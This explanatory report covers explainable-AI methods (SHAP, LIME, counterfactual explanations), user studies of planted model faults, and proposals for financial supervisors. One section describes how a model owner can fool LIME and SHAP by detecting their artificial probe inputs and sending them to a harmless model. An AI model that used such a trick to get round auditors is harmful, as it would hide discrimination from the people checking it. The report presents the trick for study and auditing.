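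Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of changing the feature and running the model again. They assume a limit on how fast the output can change, and calculate how many random trials are needed to detect that a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. For ten features changing together, roughly 20,000 trials give about a 90% chance of detection and no false alarms. For a single feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detection after five trials. Running many trials is practical for a credit model, but could take a lot of computation for a large system.

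### High scores for irrelevant features

Another criticism is based on a strict definition of relevance, under which a feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one irreducible set of features. Changing all the features in such a set together alters the outcome, but changing only some of them does not. All three features in the loan example are relevant, because C forms one such set and A and B together form another.

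*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) found cases where irrelevant features have non-zero Shapley values, where relevant features have values of zero, and where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. In a small decision tree from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example that is small enough to check by hand. A model has two yes-or-no features, here called X and Y:

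| X | Y | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| No | No | −0.5 |

Take the case where both are "yes". Changing Y makes no difference while X stays as it is, but changing X alters the output. Only X is relevant. Now calculate the Shapley values, treating all four rows as equally likely, so that the average output is 0.75:

- If X comes first, the average rises from 0.75 to 1, and Y then adds nothing.
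- If Y comes first, the average rises from 0.75 to 1.25, and X then lowers it to 1.
- X therefore gets the average of +0.25 and −0.25, which is 0.
- Y gets the average of 0 and +0.5, which is 0.25.

The feature that matters gets a score of zero, and the other feature gets all the credit. Averaging over the four rows isn't the only cause, because with a single baseline case where both features are "no", X gets 0.5 and Y gets 1.

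Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that such models exist for any number of features above two or three. They assume yes-or-no features and outputs, equally likely inputs, and exact Shapley values instead of the estimates that software usually produces. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) and Létoffé and colleagues later relax some of these assumptions and extend the criticism to models with continuous outputs, including those whose output can't jump suddenly.

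These proofs show that misleading scores are possible in models of every size, but not how common they are in the models that lenders or hospitals use. The definition of relevance is also open to dispute. Y raises the output on average across all cases, so someone interested in the model's general behaviour might reasonably call it important. But after an incident, people usually want to know what made the difference in one case, and the critics' definition suits that question better.

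*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem entirely to the quantity that SHAP divides among the features, not to the Shapley formula used to divide it. It proposes replacing that quantity with one that is 1 for a set of features if holding them at their actual values guarantees the same outcome whatever the others are, and 0 otherwise. An earlier paper, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), proposed modest changes to the SHAP software along similar lines.

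In the loan example, the corrected scores for the refusal are 0.67 for C and 0.17 each for A and B, the same as when SHAP is used to explain the decision. With the correction, irrelevant features always score zero, but the second lender, which declines anyone with C or with both A and B, still gets the same scores as the first.

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores, on 11 datasets. They measured agreement on the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. When SHAP's features were ranked by the size of their scores, average agreement ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree to 0 for a network that reads handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the decision trees. The conclusion is more accurate for boosted trees, the most popular model type among British financial firms in 2024,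 where the averages were between 0.08 and 0.43. The test also treats nuSHAP as the correct answer, so it will persuade only readers who accept the definition of relevance behind it.

Létoffé and colleagues argue that SHAP's popularity can't establish its rigour, and they want the main conclusions of studies that relied on it reassessed. They are replying to researchers who justify using SHAP by its "demonstrated effectiveness" in science and business, and by more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. That defence is stronger in research than in a dispute, because a scientist who uses SHAP to find a promising pattern can test it with another experiment, whereas a court or ombudsman may have to decide based on the explanation it receives.

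### Explanations from an interested party

A model's owner can also deliberately make LIME and Kernel SHAP give misleading explanations, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *How can we fool LIME and SHAP?* Both methods run the model on altered cases, many of which are unlike real ones. The owner can add software that recognises these artificial cases and sends them to a harmless model. The explanation then describes the harmless model, while a discriminatory one still decides real people's cases.

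In the loan example, artificial applications could be easy to recognize. If past applicants always had missed payments in both files or in neither, an application with a missed payment in only one file is probably a test. But the trick changes the answers only for artificial applications, so statistics on the lender's real decisions would still show the discrimination. An auditor can compare those decisions with the explanation, or inspect the software that surrounds the model.

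A dishonest owner may not need special software. Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for adversarial settings, such as a dispute between a bank and a customer. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise the argument, the explanations are ambiguous, organisations can manipulate them, and they can't supply a single true reason for a decision. If recent movers are disproportionately young or foreign, a lender that would rather not discuss address changes can report SHAP scores for the prediction, which put C last. A lender that wants to avoid questions about errors in its credit files can use LIME with a narrow neighbourhood, which puts C first. Both lenders would have applied a published method correctly, and bad faith would be hard to prove because so many practitioners choose methods by habit.

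Fixing the method and its settings in advance would remove some of this freedom, but the mathematical limits would remain, and the lender could still pick a convenient method at the start. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, international insurance supervisors suggest that insurers could pair complex systems with tools such as SHAP or LIME, or consider a simpler model instead where the risks are high or the tools have limitations.

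### Claims that a score can support

Importance scores are more informative when the model is simpler. If the lender's model just added 30 points for A, 30 for B and 15 for C, the SHAP scores would not change, but each would equal the number of points the applicant loses by removing that feature. Removing A or B would give 45 and removing C would give 60, so any one change would lead to approval. When a model adds up its features separately, as a traditional scorecard does, its scores support claims about what would have happened otherwise. The reader has to know that the model works this way, and can't tell from the scores alone.

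For more complicated models, a non-zero score can still prove that a model uses a feature, provided that the Shapley values are exact and absent features are filled in using the independent rule. Under these conditions, a feature that the model doesn't use scores zero. If a protected characteristic such as sex gets a non-zero score, the lender therefore can't truthfully say that the model doesn't use it. But a score of zero doesn't prove that the model doesn't use a feature, because positive and negative effects can cancel out.

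Scores can also suggest what to test first, although whether this helps people find faults faster is an empirical question. Fernández-Loría and colleagues mention research that uses importance scores to speed up the search for counterfactual explanations. In the loan example, an investigator who followed SHAP's ranking would start with A and B, find that removing either one changes nothing, and then find that removing both leads to approval. Testing C would reveal the other route to approval. With three features, the investigator could try removing every combination in seven reruns.

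## Do importance scores help engineers and regulators find faults?

An importance score can help someone find a fault only if the score reflects the fault and the person notices. Researchers test this by planting faults in models and giving people explanations of the models' outputs. In most of these experiments, people missed faults they had no prior reason to suspect, although some recent results are more encouraging.

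### Errors in the data

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work and built those problems into an exercise. Eleven practitioners at a large technology company each explored a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP on a model made of decision trees, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can read the model directly from graphs.

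| Problem | Form it took in the exercise | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38 for a tenth of the high earners | 4 |
| Outdated data | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employees | 1 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two ways | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours grouped into broad bands | 3 |
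| Too few cases | A request to improve the model using local scores for 20 errors | 8 |

Participants noticed about 2.5 problems each, though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. Nearly everyone saw that the data was old, but they could probably have seen that without SHAP. They rated their own understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw that being 38 had the strongest positive effect on income and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

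Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 practitioners about the same models. About half saw scrambled displays that showed the least important features as the most important. Scrambling made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but did not significantly affect whether they voiced suspicions or thought the model was ready to use. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in a local explanation measured, and 54.6% did not understand them at all. People with more machine learning experience were more cautious about deployment.

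Every participant had one of the tools, so the study can't show whether they would have found fewer problems without one. The study is better evidence that people trust displays they can't explain.

### False cues in images

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether importance scores reflect a fault in the model. They trained an image classifier on birds that always appeared against the sky and dogs that always appeared in front of a bamboo forest. The classifier learned the backgrounds so well that it labelled scenes without an animal with 97% accuracy. The researchers then used 15 methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, to make heat maps, which colour each part of an image by its importance score. The maps highlighted the background.

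The heat maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. When the researchers flipped the labels on 10% of the training images, the heat map for a mislabelled image looked much like the map from a model that had learned the correct label. A heat map shows which part of an image affects the output, and a dog is in the same part of the image whether it is labelled "dog" or "bird".

In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They looked at each model's predictions and heat maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. Depending on the type of heat map, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, 2 or 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds, and 1 or 2 for the model with wrong labels. Most people noticed that the background model's heat maps highlighted the wrong area, but some recommended it anyway. People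 rejected the model with wrong labels mainly because they saw that its predictions were wrong. The researchers caution that people might rely more on heat maps in a task they know less about than dog breeds.

A follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), examined false cues that users don't know about. The researchers trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a model relied on the tag, they added it to other X-rays, and they counted the model as faulty if its answer changed more than 85% of the time.

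When an X-ray contained the tag, the heat maps highlighted it, but someone who checks only X-rays without the tag would see no sign of the problem. The maps also tended to highlight the tag in models that didn't use it, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the model used it. When the false cue was a blurred background instead, the methods worked poorly even though the researchers knew what to look for.

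The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. Some participants received a warning about possible false cues. The table shows the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
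| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how much a model depends on something the user names in advance, such as a tag. People who saw these scores after a warning were the only group to reject the faulty model. The paper concludes that the other methods were ineffective, which slightly understates the effect of heat maps. Without a warning, people with heat maps rated the faulty model lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. But the heat-map group still gave the faulty model a neutral 3, which is not low enough to keep it out of a hospital.

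After an incident, investigators often have a suspect cue, so their situation is closer to that of the people who received a warning. A heat map can support their suspicion, but because of the false alarms they would still need to add or remove the cue and rerun the model, as the researchers did.

### Clinicians with a biased model

The largest trial of professional users is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). It randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read cases of acute respiratory failure, with test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They assessed two cases without AI and six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About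 half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

Clinicians working alone were 73.0% accurate. With AI, their accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heat maps raised clinicians' accuracy by about 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

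The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the deliberately biased models, which rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. To use that clue, a clinician would have to work out that the model was estimating age from the patient's bones and basing its diagnosis on that estimate. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means.

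A smaller study of accurate AI found a similarly modest effect. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw AI predictions. It was 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, but this further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

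Some medical studies report benefits. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave participants only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so it can't show whether explanations help people catch bad advice. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals strongly supported SHAP displays, and many liked that the scores matched their clinical experience, though one said they didn't know what a SHAP value was.

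In other settings, too, the popularity of importance scores is little evidence that they help people find faults. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* found that 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their rotas, and those who looked more often were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.456). The researchers didn't test whether the nurses understood the scores.

### Newer experiments with better results

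Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave people a better chance of finding faults. Their 42 participants, all with relevant work experience, predicted hourly bike rentals with help from a model that the researchers had weakened by training it on too little data. The model had learned, for example, that demand rises in high winds. Participants knew the model was imperfect. They practised on 16 cases with graphs of each feature's contribution, and saw how far off the model's predictions and their own were.

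They then made predictions on new cases for a cash bonus. Their average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. When asked where the model was least reliable, they chose the right range of values 33% of the time, about twice the 17% expected from guessing. An AI assistant that answered questions about the graphs did no better than written guidance. The study was a pilot, and because all participants had the graphs, common sense about cycling and the practice feedback may explain part of the improvement.

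*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 people without legal expertise made parole decisions. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations plus a display of possible ethnic bias in the AI. The researchers created profiles in which people of different races and sexes had the same criminal histories, to keep real disparities out of the test.

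With the bias display, participants' decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone. Their decisions were also marginally fairer than with AI recommendations but no display, and they performed the task better. The display warned only about ethnicity, so the drop in sex bias suggests that it may have made people more careful in general. The researchers generated the bias figures at random instead of computing them from a model. The experiment therefore shows that a clear warning can improve decisions, but not that real importance scores would produce the right warning.

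Two other experiments show why better scores alone may not be enough. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people saw explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct and tried to predict an artificial AI's decisions. Fewer people succeeded when the explanations were less correct, but even with fully correct ones, only some predicted well above chance. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), adding material such as accuracy statistics to explanations of biased models led people to support them without good reason, since a model can be accurate overall and still discriminate.

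### Tasks that suit importance scores

Importance scores have been most useful for spotting corrupted or leaked inputs. In the census exercise, filling in missing ages with 38 only for high earners gave the model part of the answer, and the graph for age spiked at 38. One survey participant asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Accuracy figures would not have exposed the problem, because a leak raises accuracy on any test data that contains the same leak. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) argues for explanations by pointing to faults like this, where a model is right for the wrong reasons. It also warns that local explanations help only if people examine the right cases.

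Scores can also help people choose what to test. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier was identifying wolves by the snow behind them. An engineer who sees the snow highlighted can paste the same wolf onto grass and run the classifier again. If the classifier still labels it a wolf, the snow probably wasn't the reason, and the test took only a few minutes.

Importance scores have a worse record of explaining why one case went wrong. When Kaur and colleagues asked 11 participants how to improve a model using local scores for 20 wrong predictions, 8 recognised that they couldn't do it effectively. Jabbour's clinicians judged one patient at a time, and a heat map of the patient's X-ray did not reliably show them that the model was wrong. None of these studies asked people to investigate a real incident, so they are indirect evidence. But local scores have an obvious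 limitation in such an investigation, because they show what contributed to the output but not whether the model should have used it.

### Five limitations for regulators

Regulators have less direct evidence to go on, since these experiments tested data scientists, clinicians and members of the public. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute in September 2025, list five limitations that financial supervisors should understand:

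- Explanations can be inaccurate, meaning that they do not match how the model reached its decision.
- They can be unstable, so that a small change in the input produces a very different explanation. In the loan example, an applicant with A and C but not B would also score 75, but SHAP would give A 60 points instead of 30.
- They can fail to generalise to a broader population. Even global explanations can have this problem if the model fits its training data too closely or too loosely.
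- There is no ground truth, because experts have no agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. Adebayo and colleagues could mark heat maps right or wrong only because they had planted the faults themselves.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible, as the effect of being 38 did to one of Kaur's participants.

The first four problems concern the explanations themselves, and better methods might reduce some of them. The user studies suggest that the fifth would remain even then, because it also depends on the reader.

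### Proposals for financial firms

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that for critical decisions, firms should use models that are explainable by design, or at least add sufficiently informative explanations to complex ones. They also suggest that regulators could require several explanation methods, because one may not meet the different needs of customers, managers and supervisors. This is a better reason to require several methods than the hope that they will confirm each other, since Krishna and colleagues often found that they conflict.

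Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also propose stricter standards for riskier uses, such as decisions that a firm must justify to customers or where errors could be costly. Only a few national authorities have guidelines on managing the risks of financial models, but those guidelines already require firms to rate each model by risk. A complex model gets a higher rating partly because it is hard to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it "somewhat ironic" that the toughest requirements therefore apply to the models for which they are hardest to meet.

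Their answer is a limited waiver. A firm could use a model that falls slightly short of the explanation standard if it performed clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. In return, the firm would need safeguards such as:

- frequent tests of whether the model gives consistent results, including tests by outsiders
- continuous monitoring of its outputs
- tighter control of data and more human oversight
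- automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme situations
- for high-impact uses, readiness to withdraw the model quickly when a flaw appears.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that, for models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, regulators could allow complex AI only for certain risks, or set a stricter limit on how far its results can lower the requirement. They wrote in a personal capacity, so these ideas are not official policy of the Bank for International Settlements.

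The clinical trial gives some reason to doubt consistency tests and human oversight as safeguards. A model that rates pneumonia as likely in every patient over 80 would pass a consistency test because it makes the same mistake every time. Human oversight is weaker if the overseers follow the model, as many clinicians in Jabbour's trial apparently did. Monitoring looks more promising, provided it compares predictions with confirmed outcomes for different groups.

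### Models simple enough to read

A more radical solution is to avoid models that need explaining afterwards. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) summarises her argument that explanations added later are unstable, often unfaithful to the model, and offer no formal guarantee of accountability. Rudin therefore recommends models that people can interpret directly for high-stakes decisions. With a scorecard, for example, a customer can dispute the rule that the lender applied, rather than a SHAP score that summarises the model.

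The loan model shows how little a lender may have to give up to make a model easier to explain. It is awkward to explain because A and B share 60 points. The lender could replace them with a single feature worth 60 points, a missed payment in either file, and keep 15 points for a change of address. Every applicant would get the same score and decision as before, but anyone could see that our applicant needed to remove only one of the two items to get below 70.

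Kaur and colleagues found some support for readable models. Their GAM was 90.7% accurate on test data, compared with 90.4% for the tree model that SHAP explained. Survey participants who used the GAM read its graphs more accurately and with less effort, and were more sceptical of the model when the displays were scrambled. The two tools draw their graphs differently, which may explain some of the participants' better results. People can also use a readable model uncritically, as the participant who accepted the effect of being 38 did with the GAM.

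The usual reply is that complex models can perform better, and that banning them could deprive customers and banks of the benefits of better predictions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take this trade-off seriously, but they also cite a report by Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, which argues that complex models are not always more accurate. They suggest, among other things, requiring developers to justify each complex model by comparing its performance with that of simpler ones in a range of scenarios. This seems sensible for credit scoring, where a simpler model takes little work to build and might perform better.

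Rudin's advice is less helpful for language models. Leonelli argues that it assumed organisations could still choose between a readable model and a black box, and that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. That is true of tasks such as interpreting a long letter, but an organisation can still keep the language model out of the final decision. Leonelli proposes this approach for benefit claims. A language model would extract facts from the claimant's documents, and a Bayesian network, which sets out the relevant variables and the probabilities linking them, would do the reasoning. Officials could inspect the network before anyone used it, and claimants could challenge a particular step. Leonelli acknowledges that translating ordinary language into the network's variables is still unsolved. If the language model misread a payslip, the network could use the wrong income even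 if its reasoning was sound.

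## What does a counterfactual explanation contain, and how is one found?

The lender in the loan example could tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan without the recent change of address. That is enough for a letter, but nobody could check the claim without more detail. A complete statement has five parts:

- The actual case: application 20871, with A, B and C all "yes".
- The change: C becomes "no", while A and B stay "yes".
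- The decision before and after: declined at 75 points, approved at 60.
- The system: risk score version 3.2, with a threshold of 70.
- The rule for allowed changes: any of the three features may switch to "no", whether or not the applicant could bring that about.

If the lender declined everyone with 60 points or more, removing C would no longer be enough, and the applicant would need to clear both missed payments. The explanation also assumes that the other features stay the same. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) warn in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* that people can make every recommended change and still be refused because they unknowingly changed something the explanation left out. They suggest listing the features that must not change, or recommending a slightly larger change as a buffer.

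### The closest input with a different decision

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed giving people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. In their example, a rejected loan applicant who earns £30,000 is told that the lender would have approved them at £45,000. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future, without the organisation having to explain how its model works internally.

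Their method looks for the input closest to the actual one that produces the desired output. It solves this problem:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the actual input and x′ is the proposed alternative.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the alternative, and y′ is the desired output. The squared difference between them is a penalty for missing the target.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs, which keeps the change small.
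- λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the distance. The software finds the best x′, raises λ and tries again until the output is close enough to the target.

The model stays fixed during the search. The search can end at a poor answer, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points. The different answers can also serve as alternative explanations.

The result depends heavily on how the method measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

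d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD is the median distance of a feature's values from their median. If it is £8,000 for income and one for the number of credit cards, a raise of £8,000 counts as much as one extra card. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

They tested several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The question was what would have given each student an average prediction. The table shows the answers for one black student, with race coded as 1 for black and 0 for white:

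| Method | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 |
| Squared differences, unscaled | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| The same, with race limited to 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Absolute differences divided by MAD, with race limited to 0 or 1 | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

The first answer gives the student a meaningless value for race, and the second gives an unrealistic grade average. The third, a higher exam score and being white, is easy to read. With race limited to 0 or 1, the search changed the race of both black students in the examples but none of the three white students, so the explanations revealed the model's racial bias.

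### Sets of features that reverse the decision

The definition that Fernández-Loría and colleagues use has no distance in it. Write I for the features of the case and D for the system that makes the decision. A set of features E is a counterfactual explanation if it meets three conditions:

1. E ⊆ I: the features in E are present in the case.
2. D(I − E) ≠ D(I): removing all of E changes the decision.
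3. D(I − E′) = D(I) for every smaller part E′ of E: removing only some of E does not change it.

The third condition makes the set irreducible. Fernández-Loría and colleagues call a set that meets the second condition "causal", but they mean only that it causes the system's decision, not events in the outside world.

"Removing" a feature can mean setting it to zero, the average, the most common value, or "missing" if the system accepts that. Different choices can give different explanations, so the rule for allowed changes has to specify which one is used. The 2022 journal version of the paper refers to changing inputs instead of removing them.

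In the loan example, removing a feature means switching it to "no". There are seven possible changes:

| Features switched to "no" | New score | Decision | Irreducible set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | Decline | No, the decision is the same |
| B | 75 | Decline | No, the decision is the same |
| C | 60 | Approve | Yes |
| A and B | 15 | Approve | Yes |
| A and C | 60 | Approve | No, C is enough |
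| B and C | 60 | Approve | No, C is enough |
| A, B and C | 0 | Approve | No, C is enough, and so are A and B |

The irreducible sets are therefore {C} and {A, B}. {A} and {B} each fail because the other missed payment still adds the full 60 points. {A, C} leads to approval, but A contributes nothing to that result.

An investigator who tries the smallest sets first needs only four reruns. Once removing C alone changes the decision, no larger set containing C can be irreducible, so only {A, B} is left to try. Models with many features need further shortcuts. Fernández-Loría and colleagues start with the features whose removal lowers the score most (here, C).

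The set-based search finds both {C} and {A, B}, while a search for the closest alternative would return only one of them, depending on how it measures distance. If it counted changed features, it would return {C}, since {A, B} changes two. If it treated a change of address as three times as hard as clearing one record, it would return {A, B}.

This definition works best when a system departs from its default. For an approved applicant, there may be no evidence to remove, and the only explanation is then that there was too little evidence for a refusal. The definition is therefore less useful after an incident in which a system failed to act, such as when a fraud filter let a stolen card through. But evidence can sometimes explain a failure to act. For example, a cardholder's notice of a trip abroad could explain why the system accepted a foreign payment.

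### Plausible and possible changes

A mathematically correct counterfactual can still be impractical. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of telling low-skilled mortgage applicants to double their salaries, which they may find hard without first gaining skills. The paper's algorithm looks for alternatives that resemble real cases and that a person could reach by a series of feasible changes.

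A counterfactual can be plausible without being feasible. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that someone similar with a better credit score may well exist, which makes the alternative plausible, but nobody can change their credit score directly. They divide features into three kinds: those that can't change, such as race; those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score; and those a person can act on, such as a bank balance.

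Ustun and colleagues define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features they can act on. For linear models, which add up weighted features, their software finds the easiest such change or proves that none exists, usually in under a tenth of a second. It can also handle features that change in only one direction, such as whether someone has a doctorate.

They used it to check models trained on the records of 30,000 credit card customers. Making the model rely on fewer features hardly affected its accuracy, but left some people with no way to get approved. The cause was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted. Replacing "ever" with "recently" would let people recover from a default. In another experiment, the researchers left people under 35 out of the training data. The median young adult then had to move at least one feature by 66 percentiles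 to get approved, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone.

### Several different answers

People can choose a change that suits them if they get more than one. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which generates k alternatives c₁ to cₖ together by minimising this quantity:

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

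The first term penalises alternatives that don't get the desired decision y. It falls to zero once an alternative is safely past the threshold, whereas the squared penalty used by Wachter and colleagues is zero only at an exact target score. The second term keeps the alternatives close to the actual case x, and the third rewards differences between them. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms.

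For two alternatives, the diversity term is 1 − 1/(1 + dist)², where dist is the distance between them. For yes-or-no features, the distance is the share of features that differ. In the loan example, suppose one alternative removes C and the other removes both A and B. They differ in all three features, so their diversity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If the second alternative instead removes both A and C, the two differ only in A, and their diversity is 0.44. Both pairs are equally close to the actual case on average, so the first pair scores higher overall.

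On four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's alternatives changed the decision, and they were more varied than those from other methods. They were also further from the actual case, because there is a trade-off between variety and closeness. Users can limit a feature's range or exclude it, but DiCE doesn't account for how features affect one another. For example, one of its alternatives for a higher predicted income changed the person's marital status to married.

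### Changes with side effects

Karimi and colleagues account for how changing one feature affects others. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. Under an ordinary counterfactual explanation, the applicant would need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if the applicant saves 30% of any raise, a raise of $10,000 is enough, instead of $25,000. It brings the salary to $85,000 and the balance to $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

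A recommended change can also fail because of its side effects. Moving a rice field uphill might improve the predicted harvest if nothing else changed, but higher ground is colder, so the prediction might stay the same.

Their method therefore searches for the action that takes the least effort, and calculates its consequences before running the model. On a German credit dataset, the ordinary method recommended that a 32-year-old man wait six years, while the new one recommended that he wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 refused applicants, the ordinary recommendations required an average of 39% more effort for one type of model and 65% more for another, by the researchers' own measure.

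This comparison was almost certain to favor the new method. Karimi and colleagues prove that its recommendations never require more effort if the causal model is right, and here they had estimated that model themselves with simple regressions. In practice, the main difficulty is getting the causal model right.

### Explaining a refusal and advising on the next application

Wachter and colleagues left causal models out partly because they are so hard to build. They also had a better reason, which is that people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data. A typing error in someone's income does not alter their savings, so it makes sense to change one feature and hold the rest fixed. Advice about the future needs different assumptions:

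| | Why the system refused | How to get approved next time |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version that made the decision | The version that will make the next one |
| Starting point | The inputs it received | The person's situation now |
| Features that may change | All of them | Those the person can influence |
| Other features | Stay fixed | Change as they would in real life |

Our applicant can't undo a missed payment or a move, so the practical advice is to wait until the move no longer counts as recent and hope the lender keeps the same model. For an appeal, the applicant needs the explanation of the refusal, which shows that an error in only one credit file would not have changed the decision, but errors in both would have. If both files record the same payment, one successful dispute might correct both.

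Explanations designed as advice can mislead someone investigating a past decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man about his risk of a heart attack. Telling him that it would not have warned him if he were female is useless as advice, so they suggest putting an infinite penalty on changing his sex to keep it out of the search. But the same rule would hide unlawful discrimination. Mothilal and colleagues ran DiCE without such a rule on data about American defendants, and one explanation was that the model would have granted a defendant bail if he had been white. Ustun and colleagues say that their recommended actions do not reflect the main reasons for a prediction.

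### Counterfactual explanations for prompts

A language model's input is text with no fixed list of features, and its output is also text, not a decision. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) adapt the set-based definition to this case. They look for the parts of a prompt that give the output some property, such as toxic language, and use a separate classifier to detect that property. They remove a part, which can be a word or a sentence, by replacing it with underscores, so the prompt still shows that something was there.

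A language model's output varies from run to run. When Goethals and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times, most of the stories were negative but some were positive. One different story after an edit to the prompt would therefore be weak evidence that the edit caused the difference. They run each version of a prompt many times, combine a classifier's scores for the outputs into one figure, such as an average or the share of toxic outputs, and compare it with a threshold. When they removed "horrible" from the prompt, the average sentiment became positive, though the model still wrote many negative stories.

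The search has four steps:

1. Run the original prompt repeatedly, and stop if the combined score is not above the threshold.
2. Mask each word in turn and repeat the runs. Any word whose removal brings the score below the threshold is an explanation.
3. Try combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest, and skip any that contain an explanation already found.
4. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

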